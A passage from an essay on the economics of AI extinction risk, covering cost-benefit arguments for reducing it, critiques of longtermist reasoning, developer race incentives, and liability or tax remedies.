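4. Discounting at 7 percent a year for ten years reduces this to $646 billion.

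About 80 percent of the benefit, or $517 billion, would go to Americans alive in 2025. The measures would therefore be worth their cost even without counting the benefit to people born later.

The weakest part of the calculation is the 0.1-percentage-point reduction in risk, which rests on Shulman and Thornley's judgement. They consider 0.5 points more likely, and the measures would break even for living Americans at about 0.08. AI safety and governance account for at most $10 billion of the cost, so the total is a poor guide to whether spending on them is worthwhile. On the same assumptions, spending $10 billion on them would be worthwhile for living Americans if it lowered the risk of catastrophe by about 1 in 50,000.

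Shulman and Thornley prefer this argument to a common longtermist one, which says that extinction would be an overwhelming loss because so many people could live later. They object that the longtermist argument would require governments to impose extreme burdens on living people for tiny reductions in risk. In the calculation with 100 later generations, for example, people would have to give up almost half of GDP for a decade to lower the risk from 1 percent to just over 0.5 percent. A government might have to cut pensions and medical care to fund self-sufficient underground colonies and payments to researchers who stay out of dangerous fields. Voters would soon remove a government that tried to impose such burdens.

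This is an objection to using the longtermist argument in a democracy. It doesn't show that the total view is false, because voters can reject a policy even if it would produce the best outcome. Shulman and Thornley also think that policies based on ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reduce the risk of extinction by almost as much as longtermist ones. The most effective measures would pass a cost-benefit test, and further measures would add less because they overlap. Suppose the risk from engineered pathogens is 1 percent and each of two measures would halve it. The first removes 0.5 percentage points, but the second removes only 0.25.

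Shulman and Thornley propose that governments account for future generations by spending what living people are willing to pay on their behalf. If Americans would each pay $5 a year for refuges that help survivors rebuild civilization, the government should spend $1.65 billion a year on them. This seems a reasonable rule for a democracy, but if voters stopped caring about future generations, the refuges would lose their funding, even though later people would have just as much to gain from them.

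### Developers would die too

AI developers create the risk that governments may pay to reduce. Suppose a company launches a system with a 1 percent chance of killing everyone. If each life is valued at $10 million, the cost of that risk to the 340 million people in the United States is $34 trillion. People in other countries bear the same risk, but this method gives their lives a lower value where incomes are lower, because it depends on what people can afford to pay.

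Most of these people have not agreed to the risk. Fortune (2026) reported that the computer scientist Stuart Russell accused governments of letting companies "essentially play Russian roulette with every human being on earth". Jones writes that AI labs' actions have huge externalities and that the outcome without intervention is almost certainly Pareto inefficient. None of these points depends on counting future people.

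AI developers would bear only part of the harm from extinction, so the risk of dying along with everyone else gives them only part of the reason to be careful. A commenter on the online post *Stress externalities more in AI safety pitches* points out that shareholders of a company that emits carbon dioxide also live with the damage, but bear only a tiny fraction of it.

Suppose 5,000 people own and run the AI company, and launching would bring them an expected $1 trillion, or $200 million each. At the usual value of life, a 1 percent risk of death costs each of them $100,000. Even for an owner who valued their own life at $1 billion, the risk would cost only $10 million. All of them could therefore favour the launch for selfish reasons. At the usual value, they would be considering only their own $500 million share of a total cost of at least $34 trillion.

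Katja Grace makes the same point in AI Impacts' *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (2022), and adds that developers have even less reason to hold back if they expect someone else to take the risk anyway. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), Tan analyses this as a race between two developers.

For example, suppose the first developer to launch gains $100 billion if all goes well and the other gains nothing. Whoever launches, there is a 10 percent chance of a disaster that costs each developer $2 trillion, an expected loss of $200 billion each. A developer who launches first also has an expected gain of $90 billion, for a net expected loss of $110 billion. A developer who lets the rival go first expects to lose the full $200 billion. Each therefore wants to launch first, although both would be better off if neither launched. The size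 of the disaster doesn't change this preference, because a developer loses the same amount from it whoever launches first.

This result assumes that the rival will launch anyway and that its system will be just as dangerous. If the rival would take more care, waiting would reduce the risk. Tan also cites Abraham, Kavner and Moon, who found that mutual restraint can be stable if developers choose before the race begins and the expected cost of disaster exceeds the advantage of going first. But Tan finds that developers launch too early even when they fully count their own losses, because each ignores the equal loss to the other. In reality, billions of other people would die too.

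Tan proposes holding developers liable for harm and making the winning developer share its gains. No court could collect damages after human extinction, so liability for smaller accidents would have to deter developers, or a government would have to charge them in advance. Jones suggests taxing the chips used for AI and spending the revenue on safety research. Developers may also underestimate the danger, in which case they would need better information as well as a tax. Information alone would not make a company's owners take everyone else's lives into account.

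A launch could also bring large benefits to people outside the company, as in Bostrom's model. Jones's slides summarise an earlier paper in which AI raises economic growth to 10 percent a year but carries a one-time risk of killing everyone. Under one standard assumption about how much people value extra income, they would accept a risk of up to 33 percent. If extra income matters less to them as they get richer, the limit falls to 2 percent or less, though it can rise to about 25 percent if AI also halves death rates. Living people could therefore disagree widely about how much risk is acceptable, and those who would have refused the risk still bear an external cost.

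Counting the unborn would make little difference to what a company should pay for imposing a 1 percent risk, since no company could pay the $34 trillion cost to living Americans anyway. It would make a large difference for much smaller risks. If the risk is one in a million, the cost to living Americans is $3.4 billion, which a large company could afford. Adding 100 later generations on Jones's assumptions raises the cost to about $680 billion, which might make an otherwise worthwhile launch not worthwhile.
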